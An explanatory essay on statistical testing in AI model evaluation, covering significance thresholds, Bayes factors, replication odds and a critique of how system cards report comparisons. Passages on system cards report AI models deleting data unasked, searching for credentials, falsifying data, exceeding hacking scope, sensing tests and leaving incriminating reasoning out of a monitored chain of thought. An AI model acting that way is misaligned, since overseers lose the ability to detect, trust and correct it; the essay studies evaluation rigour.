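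The design implies 90 responses to high-status names and 87 to low-status names for each gender, so each effect has a standard error of about 0.15. If the effect for women is close to zero, as the overall figure suggests, the difference between the effects for men and women has a z of about 3.2. A direct test might therefore have supported the claim about sentence complexity. The claim about tone has much weaker support. Answers to high-status women were 0.32 standard deviations more positive, compared with 0.48 for both genders together, and Abeliuk and colleagues say the effect for men was about the same as the overall effect. The difference of roughly 0.16 between men and women has a p-value near 0.5.

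Even the result for sentence complexity depends on only four first names. The study used many surnames but only one first name for each combination of gender and status (Agustín and Byron for men, Agustina and Nayareth for women). The apparent difference between men and women could come from something particular to one of those names, and adding surnames or prompts wouldn't reveal it.

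## Results near the significance threshold

Gemma-7B's 0.46-point lead over Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, from the leaderboard reanalysis discussed earlier, is very close to the significance threshold. Kotawala applied four standard tests to this pair, and the lead was significant in two of them.

| Test | Result | Significant at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test | p = 0.049 | Yes |
| Mid-p test | p = 0.049 | Yes |
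| Exact test | p = 0.054 | No |
| Paired bootstrap | 95% interval includes zero | No |

A change on one question could move either p-value across the 0.05 threshold. If Llama had also got one of the 295 questions that only Gemma got right, McNemar's test would give p = 0.053. If Gemma alone had been right on 296 questions, the exact test would give about 0.049. An evaluator who chooses the test after seeing these results is also choosing whether the difference counts as significant, so the choice of test belongs in the plan.

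### The evidence on either side of 0.05

Nothing happens to the evidence at 0.05. A p-value of 0.049 corresponds to a gap of 1.97 standard errors and a p-value of 0.051 to one of 1.95. The Bayes factor puts this on a scale of evidence. It is the probability of the data if there is an effect, divided by their probability if there is none. Its value depends on how large an effect the evaluator expected, but for p-values below about 0.37 there is a widely used upper bound:

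highest Bayes factor = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a best case for an effect, under reasonable assumptions. The values in the table's last column hold if an effect and no effect were equally likely beforehand.

| p-value | Highest Bayes factor | Lowest probability that there is no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.6 | 38% |
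| 0.054 | 2.3 | 30% |
| 0.049 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.005 | 13.9 | 7% |
| 0.001 | 53 | 2% |

The two HellaSwag p-values provide almost equally weak evidence that the models differ. In either case, the data are at most 2.5 times as likely if the models differ as they are if the models are equal.

A result with a p-value just under 0.05 can look stronger when it is reported only as "p below 0.05" than when the exact value is given. Bayarri and colleagues divide a test's power by its significance level to get a rejection ratio, which is 10 to 1 for a test with 50% power at the 0.05 level. That ratio averages over every significant result, including those with p-values of 0.0001. For a result with p = 0.049, the data favor a real effect over no effect by at most 2.5 to 1, which is a good reason to publish exact p-values.

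The bound also shows how much someone must already believe in an effect for the common misreading of p to hold. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) derives the condition for the probability of a false positive to equal the p-value. By its formula, a p-value of 0.05 requires the prior probability of no effect to be at most 11%. (The text gives 15.2% for that p-value and 11.4% for 0.005, which doesn't match the formula.)

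### When the same p-value favours no effect

The actual Bayes factor can be far below the bound. The table gives it for the HellaSwag pair under different assumptions about the size of the gap, using a normal distribution centred on zero.

| Typical gap expected if the models differ | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 2.1 to 1 for a difference |
| 1 point | 1.4 to 1 for a difference |
| 5 points | 3 to 1 for no difference |
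| 23 points | 14 to 1 for no difference |

A gap of 0.46 points would be less likely if the models usually differed by 23 points than if they were equal. The last row uses a common default prior, which carries as much information as a single question. Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, show that with this kind of default, the Bayes factor for no effect is roughly 3 × p × √n when p is below 0.10. The same p-value is therefore weaker evidence of an effect in a larger sample. In their example, p = 0.01 favours an effect by 3.65 to 1 with 50 observations, but favours no effect by 3.63 to 1 with 10,000.

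The formula matched standard Bayes factors well in 704 published t-tests, so the problem is the default prior. It is a poor choice for comparing two similar models on a long benchmark, because nobody expects a gap of 23 points. An evaluator who expects a gap of about one point should state that expectation and use it to set the prior.

These calculations also treat a difference of exactly zero as a real possibility, which isn't always sensible. Bayarri and colleagues contrast adding steroids to chemotherapy, which might do nothing, with replacing chemotherapy by radiation, where an effect of exactly zero is implausible. Similarly, a small change to a prompt might do nothing, but exact equality between two separately trained models is implausible. If the only question is which model is better, the p-value is less misleading. As Aust and colleagues explain, half the two-sided p-value is then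 approximately the probability that the model with the higher score is actually worse, provided that the evaluator had no prior expectation about the gap. For Gemma and Llama that probability is 2.4%, or about 4% for an evaluator who expected gaps of around 0.4 points, so Gemma is probably better at HellaSwag, though the difference is too small to matter much.

### What a repeat would find

If a test gives p near 0.05 and the true effect equals the observed one, a repeat of the test has about a 50% chance of being significant. *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* (2018) finds the same chance when the calculation allows for uncertainty in the observed effect.

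The real chance is usually lower, because results that only just reach significance tend to come from smaller true effects and some luck. For the evaluator who expected gaps of around 0.4 points, the chance is about 36%. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimated how true effects vary within a field, then calculated how often a published experimental finding with a given p-value would be significant again, in the same direction, with the same sample size. For p = 0.05, the chance ranged from 10% to 25% across experimental economics, psychology and social science. In experimental economics, it was 40% for p = 0.01 and reached 80% only for p-values below 0.00006.

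These figures result from low power, not publication bias. Journals that select studies by p-value change how many findings with p = 0.05 are published, but not the mix of true effects behind those findings. In economics research with larger samples, the chance at p = 0.05 rose to 34% for randomised trials and to between 43% and 50% for observational studies. Long AI benchmarks may resemble these larger studies, but the percentages depend on the true effects in each field, so they don't transfer directly.

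Vu and Faridani checked their predictions against real replications and found that they were more accurate than prediction markets. They also calculated how much a single replication should change a reader's mind about a finding. In experimental economics, the true effect behind a finding with p = 0.05 has a 16% chance of being close to zero. A successful replication lowers that chance to 2%, while a failed one raises it only to 21%, because replications often fail even when the effect is real.

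### Why significant estimates are too large

Suppose the true gap between two models equals one standard error, which on HellaSwag would be 0.23 points. Only observed gaps above 1.96 standard errors are significant, so every significant estimate is at least about twice the true gap. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, give a formula for the average excess. With φ and Φ for the normal curve's height and cumulative probability, θ for the true effect in standard errors and c for the threshold, it is

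[φ(c − θ) + φ(c + θ) − 2θ × (1 − Φ(c + θ))] / [2 − Φ(c − θ) − Φ(c + θ)]

When the true effect is one standard error (θ = 1) and the significance threshold is c = 1.96, significant estimates exceed the true effect by an average of 0.2536/0.1701 = 1.49 standard errors. They therefore average 2.49 standard errors, about two and a half times the true effect. On HellaSwag, they would average 0.58 points when the true effect is 0.23.

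| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Average exaggeration | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 4.8 times | 9% |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 times | 1% |
| 2 | 52% | 1.4 times | Almost none |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 times | Almost none |

Confidence intervals are also affected. Van Zwet and Cator prove that when power is below 50%, the 95% intervals of significant results contain the true effect less than 95% of the time. When the true effect is one standard error, they contain it 84% of the time.

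Such low power is common in medicine. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) puts the median power of clinical trials at 13%, at which a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a more extreme example from Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, a study with 6% power, at which significant results exaggerate the effect by a factor of 9.7 and have the wrong sign 24% of the time. It warns against using an exaggerated estimate to plan the next study. By Kotawala's formula, detecting a gap of 0.46 points on HellaSwag with 80% power takes about 20,000 questions, or about 80,000 if the true gap is half as large.

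### "Marginally significant" and "trend"

Researchers often describe a p-value slightly above 0.05 as "marginally significant" or "a trend towards significance". Anton Olsson-Collentine and colleagues (2019) searched 44,200 psychology articles and found 42,504 p-values between 0.05 and 0.10. Researchers had described almost 40% of these as marginally significant. The share ranged from 30% in clinical psychology to 45% in organisational psychology, and it did not rise in any discipline between 1985 and 2016.

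"Marginally significant" describes the evidence accurately if the author applies it to p-values on both sides of the threshold, since HellaSwag's 0.049 is as marginal as its 0.054. In Vu and Faridani's estimates for experimental economics, the chance of replication rises only from 19% at p = 0.10 to 25% at p = 0.05. The phrase is misleading when an author uses it to claim an effect that failed the planned test but treats 0.049 as settled. Counting results up to 0.10 as positive also raises the false positive rate, because it amounts to using a 10% significance level.

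"Trend" is worse because it implies that more data would bring significance. Take a result with p = 0.08 and double the number of questions:

| True effect | Chance that p falls below 0.05 | Chance that p rises above 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| As large as observed | 77% | 15% |
| Half as large | 44% | 44% |
| Zero | 15% | 77% |

Calling a result near the significance threshold a "trend" assumes that the effect is real, which the test was supposed to establish. In a paper about successive versions of a model, readers may also take "trend" to mean a change over time that nobody tested.

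### A stricter threshold, or none

Daniel Benjamin, James Berger and 70 colleagues proposed in *Redefine Statistical Significance* (2018) that claims of new discoveries should need a p-value below 0.005, and that results between 0.005 and 0.05 should be called "suggestive". One of their reasons was that the upper bound on the Bayes factor rises from 2.5 at p = 0.05 to about 14 at p = 0.005. *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (2023) supports the proposal with a different calibration, in which p = 0.005 leaves a 4.8% probability of no effect if the prior odds are even. That implies a Bayes factor of about 20, which exceeds the bound.

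The new threshold needs about 70% more questions for the same power, as a Bonferroni correction for ten tests does. If the number of questions stays the same, the test misses more real effects and further exaggerates the ones it detects. Van Zwet and Cator warn about this. By their formula, the average exaggeration for a true effect of one standard error rises from 2.5 to 3.2 times. A stricter threshold is therefore most useful to evaluators who can use longer benchmarks.

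Blakeley McShane, Gelman and colleagues went further in *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2019). They argue that any threshold turns continuous evidence into a false yes or no, and that a threshold of 0.005 would still leave some results marginal. They would report the p-value as one piece of evidence alongside the quality of the data, earlier findings, the plausibility of the explanation and the consequences of being wrong.

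John Ioannidis raised the main objection the same year. Without a rule fixed in advance, he argued, researchers can interpret any result in their own favour. Developers who test their own models have an interest in doing so. Some decisions are also binary, such as whether to release a model, but they don't require a threshold of 0.05. Daniël Lakens and colleagues argue in *Justify Your Alpha* (2018) that researchers should choose and defend a significance level for each study. A safety evaluator could reasonably use 0.10 or 0.20 if missing a rise in harmful responses would be far worse than a false alarm. A leaderboard requires no such decision, so it can show the gap and its confidence interval without labelling the gap significant or not.

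### Three sigma, five sigma and looking elsewhere

Particle physicists express significance in standard errors, or sigma. By convention, three sigma is "evidence" of a new effect and five sigma is a "discovery". They usually quote one-sided p-values, which are about 1 in 740 for three sigma and 1 in 3.5 million for five.

Physicists use such strict thresholds partly because they search many places at once. A new particle would appear as a bump at an unknown mass, so an experiment checks a range of masses. The table gives the chance of at least one false alarm if the places are independent.

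| Places searched | Three sigma | Five sigma |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 0.00003% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 0.03% |

Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect and correct for it. The local p-value is the chance of a bump at least this large at one particular mass. The global p-value is the chance of a bump that large anywhere in the range, which physicists estimate by simulating experiments with no new particle. The permutation test on the largest slice statistic makes the same correction for a benchmark.

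The correction can be large. In 2015, the ATLAS experiment at CERN recorded an excess of photon pairs at a mass of about 750 GeV. Its published analysis gave a local significance of 3.9 sigma but a global significance of only 2.1 sigma, and the excess disappeared in the 2016 data.

Detecting a 2-point effect in the running example with 80% power takes about 5,500 questions at three sigma and about 12,800 at five sigma. Those numbers are practical when grading is automatic, but a stricter threshold doesn't protect against bias. In 2011, the OPERA experiment reported a result of about six sigma that neutrinos travelled faster than light, but the cause was a badly connected fibre-optic cable. A grader that favours one model could similarly produce a five-sigma lead.

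### Showing that two models are equivalent

Even the highest possible p-value doesn't show that two models are equal. Suppose an old model and a new one each respond harmfully to 10 of 1,000 separate prompts. The p-value is 1, but the new model's true rate could still be 0.7 percentage points higher than the old model's, which would be a large increase on a rate of 1%.

To support a claim of equality, an evaluator needs an equivalence test:

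1. Before seeing the results, choose a margin, which is the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Test whether A's lead is below the positive margin, using a one-sided test at 0.05.
3. Test whether A's lead is above the negative margin in the same way.
4. Declare the models equivalent if both tests are significant.

An equivalence test passes when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margins. For Gemma and Llama, that interval runs from 0.08 to 0.84 points. With a margin of 1 point, the models are equivalent, and the larger of the two one-sided p-values is about 0.01. The difference is also significant under McNemar's test. Both results can hold because the gap is probably above zero and almost certainly below one point. With a margin of half a point, the equivalence test fails.

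If the two models are truly equal, 80% power takes

N = (1.645 + 1.28)² × σ² / margin²

Showing that models A and B score within 2 points of each other takes about 3,200 questions if their true accuracies are equal and exactly one of them is correct on 15% of questions. If A is truly 1 point ahead, the difference is closer to the 2-point margin, and the test needs about 9,300 questions.

A safety evaluator usually cares only about whether a new model is less safe than the last. A non-inferiority test uses only the half of the procedure that tests whether the harmful-response rate has risen by less than the margin. Ruling out a rise of half a percentage point with 80% power takes about 4,900 separate prompts per model when both true rates are 1%. The margin has to reflect the severity of the harm, because almost any model will pass if the margin is wide enough.

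### The biology trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. A false alarm and a false reassurance would both be harmful. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 of them could use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 could use only the internet. They worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The pre-registered primary outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

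| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, everyone | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The primary result doesn't rule out that AI helped. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. In percentage points, the interval is roughly −10 to +7.

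Hong and colleagues planned the trial around a rise in success from 18.8% to 40.4%, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected a rise from 12% to 27%. The results rule out increases of 22 or 15 percentage points, but not a doubling of the success rate, because doubling a rate of 6.6% adds fewer than 7 points. So few people succeeded that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would have raised success to about 12%.

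The cell culture result is marginal. Among all participants it misses the threshold, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.12. The p-value of 0.025 comes from leaving out 25 people who attended too few sessions, which weakens the protection that randomisation gives. Hong and colleagues also did not correct across the four individual tasks they tested, because they argued that each measures a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction would raise 0.025 to 0.10. They still write in their discussion that AI access "did improve cell culture performance", relying partly on evidence that the AI group succeeded about six days sooner (p = 0.02). An improvement is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is suggestive at most.

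To use the data more fully, they then fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates that AI access multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1. For the three core tasks in sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. (The upper limit of 2.62 matches the one for the primary outcome by coincidence.)

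If the model is right, these data make a benefit of more than about 2.6 times on a typical task unlikely. The interval runs from a 26% reduction to a large improvement, so it includes no effect. An equivalence test would pass with an upper margin of three times but fail with a margin of two. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that few people had succeeded. Five tasks also give little information about how much the effect varies between tasks. Other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

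The summary that the models "did not substantially increase" completion is therefore defensible only if "substantially" means something like a threefold increase. Partial progress suggests some benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and for each of the four tasks analysed this way, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. But the same people contributed results to multiple steps, and later steps depend on earlier ones, so the lead at 21 steps is much weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent.

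The trial also doesn't show what a trained biologist, a more skilled user of AI or a newer model could achieve. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their estimate as a worst case. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project, so the trial didn't directly measure AI's effect on those tasks.

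## What developers, researchers and standards bodies report

Hong and colleagues registered a primary outcome for the biology trial and published the counts behind their results. Papers that introduce language model benchmarks rarely include that much. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 such papers in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 16.0% (about 71) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

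### How the survey chose and counted papers

Bean and colleagues selected the papers in four steps.

1. They collected 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The papers date from 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and from 2020 to 2024 for the others.
2. They kept the 2,189 papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model".
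3. GPT-4o mini screened out papers that weren't about capabilities, reported no benchmark results or needed audio or video. This left 522. On a sample of 50 papers, the screening had an F1 score of 84% against human labels.
4. A team of 29 experts checked the 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

The 16.0% includes any paper that reported error bars, even without a statistical test, so the share with a formal test may be lower. Bean and colleagues later describe the same 16.0% more narrowly, as benchmarks that "conduct any statistical testing". They also credit GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, with reporting standard deviations over multiple runs, but these do not capture the variation between questions.

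The 16% figure is approximate because most papers had one main reviewer. Two people independently reviewed a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement over 30 questions averaged a kappa of 0.524, which for a yes-or-no question would mean agreeing 76% of the time. Errors of that size would be very unlikely to turn 16% into a majority.

The survey also found that benchmark developers rarely draw questions at random, although claims about generalised accuracy assume they do. Only 7.0% of the benchmarks relied entirely on random sampling from a defined set of tasks, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that were easy to get.

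Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark papers justify their statistical power and give uncertainty estimates for all primary scores. The other two items on their statistical checklist are about human or subjective ratings, and no item covers testing many slices.

### Three comparisons in the GPT-6 Astra system card

The survey doesn't cover system cards, the reports on safety and capability tests that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mainly compares Astra, released in September, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows what accompanies three of the comparisons in the text.

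| Astra against Sol | Trials | Interval or test | Slices | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe misalignment flags: 0.063% against 0.135% | 54,218 matched tasks | Not given | 11 categories | Not given |
| Misaligned outcomes in office tasks, with a safety policy: 3.0% against 8.0% | Not given | Not given | 7 categories | Not given |
| HealthBench, a test of health advice: 58.3 against 57.0 | Not given | Not given | 4 versions | Not given |

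With no interval, there is no unit of resampling to report either.

For the first comparison, OpenAI replayed past coding tasks from its own staff. Each model wrote the next turn of every task, and a monitoring model rated the severity of any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitoring model flagged Astra 34 times at severity 3 or above and Sol 73 times.

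Those counts are enough to run the missing test. If no task produced a flag for both models, there are 107 discordant pairs, and McNemar's test gives z = 39/√107 = 3.77 and p ≈ 0.0002. Any overlap would make p smaller. Astra had 53% fewer flags (95% interval roughly 30% to 69%). Tasks from one employee or project may be related, but that clustering would have to multiply the variance by 3.7 to make the difference non-significant.

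The monitor is a more serious problem than chance. OpenAI judged misalignment from each model's chain of thought, and it reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the monitor were only 47% as likely to catch a severe action by Astra as one by Sol, the two models would have the same true rate of severe actions, and running more tasks wouldn't reveal this. OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model showed signs of knowing it was being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags, but this check can't detect what a model leaves out of its reasoning.

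OpenAI also reports that Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, against the general trend, but doesn't give the size of the increase in the text. With 11 categories, the increase would need a p-value below 0.0045 to count as an established deterioration under a Bonferroni correction. A possible harm deserves further tests even if its p-value is well above that threshold.

### Small rates and changing rankings

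The office tasks test whether an agent causes harm while using email, browsers and similar tools. OpenAI ran them with and without a policy that tells the agent when to ask the user for approval, and concludes that the policy further reduced Astra's rate of misaligned outcomes, from 3.4% to 3.0%. Detecting a true drop of that size with 80% power takes at least 2,000 tasks in each condition, and about 30,000 if the failures in the two conditions are unrelated.

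Some categories may contain only a few failures. With the policy, the rates of service disruption for four models were 0.6%, 0.3%, 1.0% and 0.3%. These rates match two, one, three and one failures in about 310 runs, although larger counts from proportionally more runs would also fit. If the smallest counts are right, Astra had one failure in this category and Sol had three, a difference with p ≈ 0.6.

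On HealthBench, the choice of measure matters as much as sampling error. Longer answers tend to score higher, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length, as it did in other recent system cards.

| | Adjusted for length | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.0 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 58.4 |

Astra leads Sol by 1.3 points on both scales, but it leads Terra by 1.3 points on one and trails it by 1.8 on the other. The adjustment is reasonable, and its use in earlier cards makes it somewhat less likely that it was chosen for its result. But an interval around 58.3 would not show that the ranking depends on the adjustment. An interval also would not have revealed the misconfigured runs that led OpenAI to revise Astra's health scores 19 days after release.

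OpenAI mentions statistical significance for one result, in tests with harmful images. It reports that Astra generally improved on Sol and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant", but does not name the test or give an interval there. A non-significant regression could still be real. For example, a slice of 200 prompts on which the models disagree 5% of the time has a minimum detectable effect of about 4 points. An upper limit on the regression would be more useful. OpenAI is also uneven in applying a significance test to the regression but not to the improvements. Elsewhere in the card, "significantly" often seems to mean only "a lot", as in "significantly safer".

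Reporting is better for OpenAI's results on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI gives labelled 95% confidence intervals for these results. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI didn't use to generate training data. OpenAI doesn't say in its description whether the intervals account for similarities between prompts from the same attacker.

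The card gives counts for outside evaluators' results. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges and found out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 samples, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. The 95% intervals are about 0.10% to 0.27% and 27% to 46%, so chance doesn't explain the gap. However, all 10,000 runs used one task, so they count as only one independent observation about falsification in general. Apollo also found frequent signs that Astra knew it was being tested, and doesn't treat the low rate as substantial evidence of alignment.

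### Anthropic's comparisons

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of forbidden requests, compared with 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. The higher rate is in bold, and Anthropic concludes that the newer model refuses more reliably. In an unpaired test, this 1.49-point gap would be significant only with about 670 or more independent prompts per model, so readers can't judge the claim without knowing the number of distinct prompts.

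In September 2026, Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that Mythos 5.1 "substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all cyber evaluations". Counting the evaluations on which Mythos 5.1 scored higher doesn't establish that it really improved on almost all of them, but a partial conjunction test could give a lower bound on the number with a real improvement.

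### What an unlabelled error bar hides

Error bars don't help much if readers can't tell what they show. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, so a bar showing one standard error on each side is about half as wide. Suppose two models that answered different questions score 5 points apart, and each score has an unlabelled bar of ±2 points. The p-value for the difference is about 0.08 if the bars show standard errors and about 0.0005 if they show 95% intervals.

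Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found several practices on developers' and evaluators' charts:

- Google DeepMind gave the accuracy of a mathematics system with standard errors.
- Scale AI printed a "±" figure without a label, and called it a "range" on its full leaderboard.
- Epoch AI labelled its bars as standard errors in only two views of an interactive chart.
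- METR labelled its 95% confidence intervals, though the bars were faint and the label appeared only when a reader pointed at them.
- Anthropic described the bars on recent benchmark results as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems".

Anthropic's label describes the resampling but doesn't specify whether the error bar is a standard error or a confidence interval, or what the confidence level is. The wording suggests that the bootstrap resamples the answers to each problem but keeps the problems fixed. Error bars computed this way describe performance on the benchmark's own problems and can be far too narrow for new ones, as they were in Zhou and colleagues' data on programming problems.

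Arawjo recommends labelled 95% intervals, because readers tend to treat bars that don't overlap as proof of a difference. In the running example, model A scores 80% and model B scores 78%, with standard errors of about 0.9 points. The paired test, which is the right one here, gives p ≈ 0.021, while the unpaired test gives p ≈ 0.12. The 95% intervals overlap, which wrongly suggests that the difference isn't significant. Bars of one standard error don't overlap, but they suggest the right conclusion only by luck. Neither chart shows the correlation between the two models' scores, which the correct p-value depends on.

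| Bars that just touch | p-value if the scores are independent | p-value if they correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error each side | 0.16 | 0.046 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.006 | 0.0001 |

A developer comparing two models on the same questions should plot the difference between their scores with its own 95% interval. Labelled intervals around each score are still useful for judging the scores separately.

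Arawjo also suggests replacing hard-edged bars with bars that fade out between the 95% and 99.9% limits. This follows experiments by Michael Correll and Michael Gleicher, who found in 2014 that hard edges encourage readers to treat values as either inside or outside the margin of error. Fading bars still need a label, as ordinary bars do.

### Advice and obligations

Official bodies ask for some of the missing information, mostly in voluntary guidance. NIST released AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, as an initial public draft in January 2026, described its practices as preliminary and invited comments until 31 March. The international measurement network still linked to that draft in July. NIST has also published a companion report on statistical models, AI 800-3 by Keller and colleagues, which explains methods but doesn't set reporting rules.

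Researchers at Princeton University quote parts of the draft in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The draft distinguishes variation in a model's answers from variation in the choice of questions, and recommends that evaluators consider publishing item-level results as well as totals. Item-level results would let outsiders run the paired test. The draft also includes a practice on making properly qualified claims. Neither NIST's announcement nor the Princeton comment mentions multiple comparisons.

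The July 2026 document is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which advises third-party evaluators on automated tests. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the network. It asks evaluators to do the following:

- Use power analysis, where possible, to choose the number of questions.
- Report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals with the results.
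- Run each question more than once and document how many times.
- Check an automated judge against human judgements on a representative sample.
- Adjust prompts and settings on different questions from those used for the final result.

For the last of these, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. The split prevents evaluators from fitting prompts to the test, but it reduces power. With 2,000 questions and 15% discordant pairs, the minimum detectable effect is 2.4 points for the full set and 4.4 to 5.4 points for the final evaluation set. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more, so an evaluator with a very large benchmark can tune on a smaller share.

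The document's scope excludes the interpretation of results, red-team tests, agentic evaluations and tests of how models are inclined to behave. Much of the Astra card falls into those groups. The glossary describes pre-registration as best practice, but the guidance doesn't mention multiple comparisons. An evaluator could follow all of the guidance, test 40 slices and report only the two with p-values below 0.05.

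The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models. Providers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice and use it to show that they comply with the Act. According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The network's one-sentence summary doesn't mention significance tests or multiple comparisons, but a difference picked from many slices without a correction has weak internal validity and is unlikely to reproduce. Reporting it as a finding would therefore be hard to reconcile with those requirements.

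### A model report of one slice analysis

The following invented report includes all the missing items. Models A and B answer 2,400 questions, three on each of 800 passages, divided equally among four subjects. Before the run, the evaluator registered one primary test of the overall difference and four slice tests. The slice tests would count only if the primary test was significant, which keeps the chance of any false positive among the five tests to at most 5%.

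| Comparison | Status | A's lead, in points | 95% interval, widened for the family | Questions | Passages | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | Planned, primary test | 2.3 | 0.6 to 4.0 | 2,400 | 800 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Law | Planned, family of 4 | 5.0 | 0.8 to 9.2 | 600 | 200 | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Medicine | Planned, family of 4 | 3.8 | −0.4 to 8.1 | 600 | 200 | 0.024 | 0.072 |
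| Finance | Planned, family of 4 | 1.0 | −3.2 to 5.2 | 600 | 200 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| History | Planned, family of 4 | −0.7 | −4.9 to 3.6 | 600 | 200 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Law questions with tables | Exploratory, 40 slices searched | 15.0 | −8.5 to 38.5 | 60 | 20 | 0.026 | 1.00 |

> Model A scored 81.0% and model B scored 78.7%, a lead of 2.3 points for A (95% interval 0.6 to 4.0, p = 0.007). A alone was right on 208 questions and B alone on 153. All tests are paired and two-sided, with standard errors clustered by passage. Among the four planned slices, only law shows a significant lead after Holm's correction. The result for medicine is inconclusive. A test for differences between the four leads gives p = 0.07, which doesn't establish that A's advantage depends on the subject. The slice tests had 80% power only for leads of about 5.7 points or more, so the estimate for law may be too high. The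 lead on law questions with tables was found by searching the results after the run and needs to be tested on new passages. The intervals apply to new passages of the same kinds, but not to retrained versions of either model.

The intervals for the slices use a Bonferroni correction, which is slightly stricter than Holm's. Without a correction, the interval for medicine would run from 0.5 to 7.2 points and appear significant, even though the adjusted p-value is 0.072.

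Without the rest of the table, an announcement that A is "15 points better on legal tables (p = 0.026)" would be arithmetically correct but very misleading. The evaluator should also publish the 2,400 pairs of results with their passage labels, so that readers can recompute every row and correct for a different family of tests if they disagree with this one.
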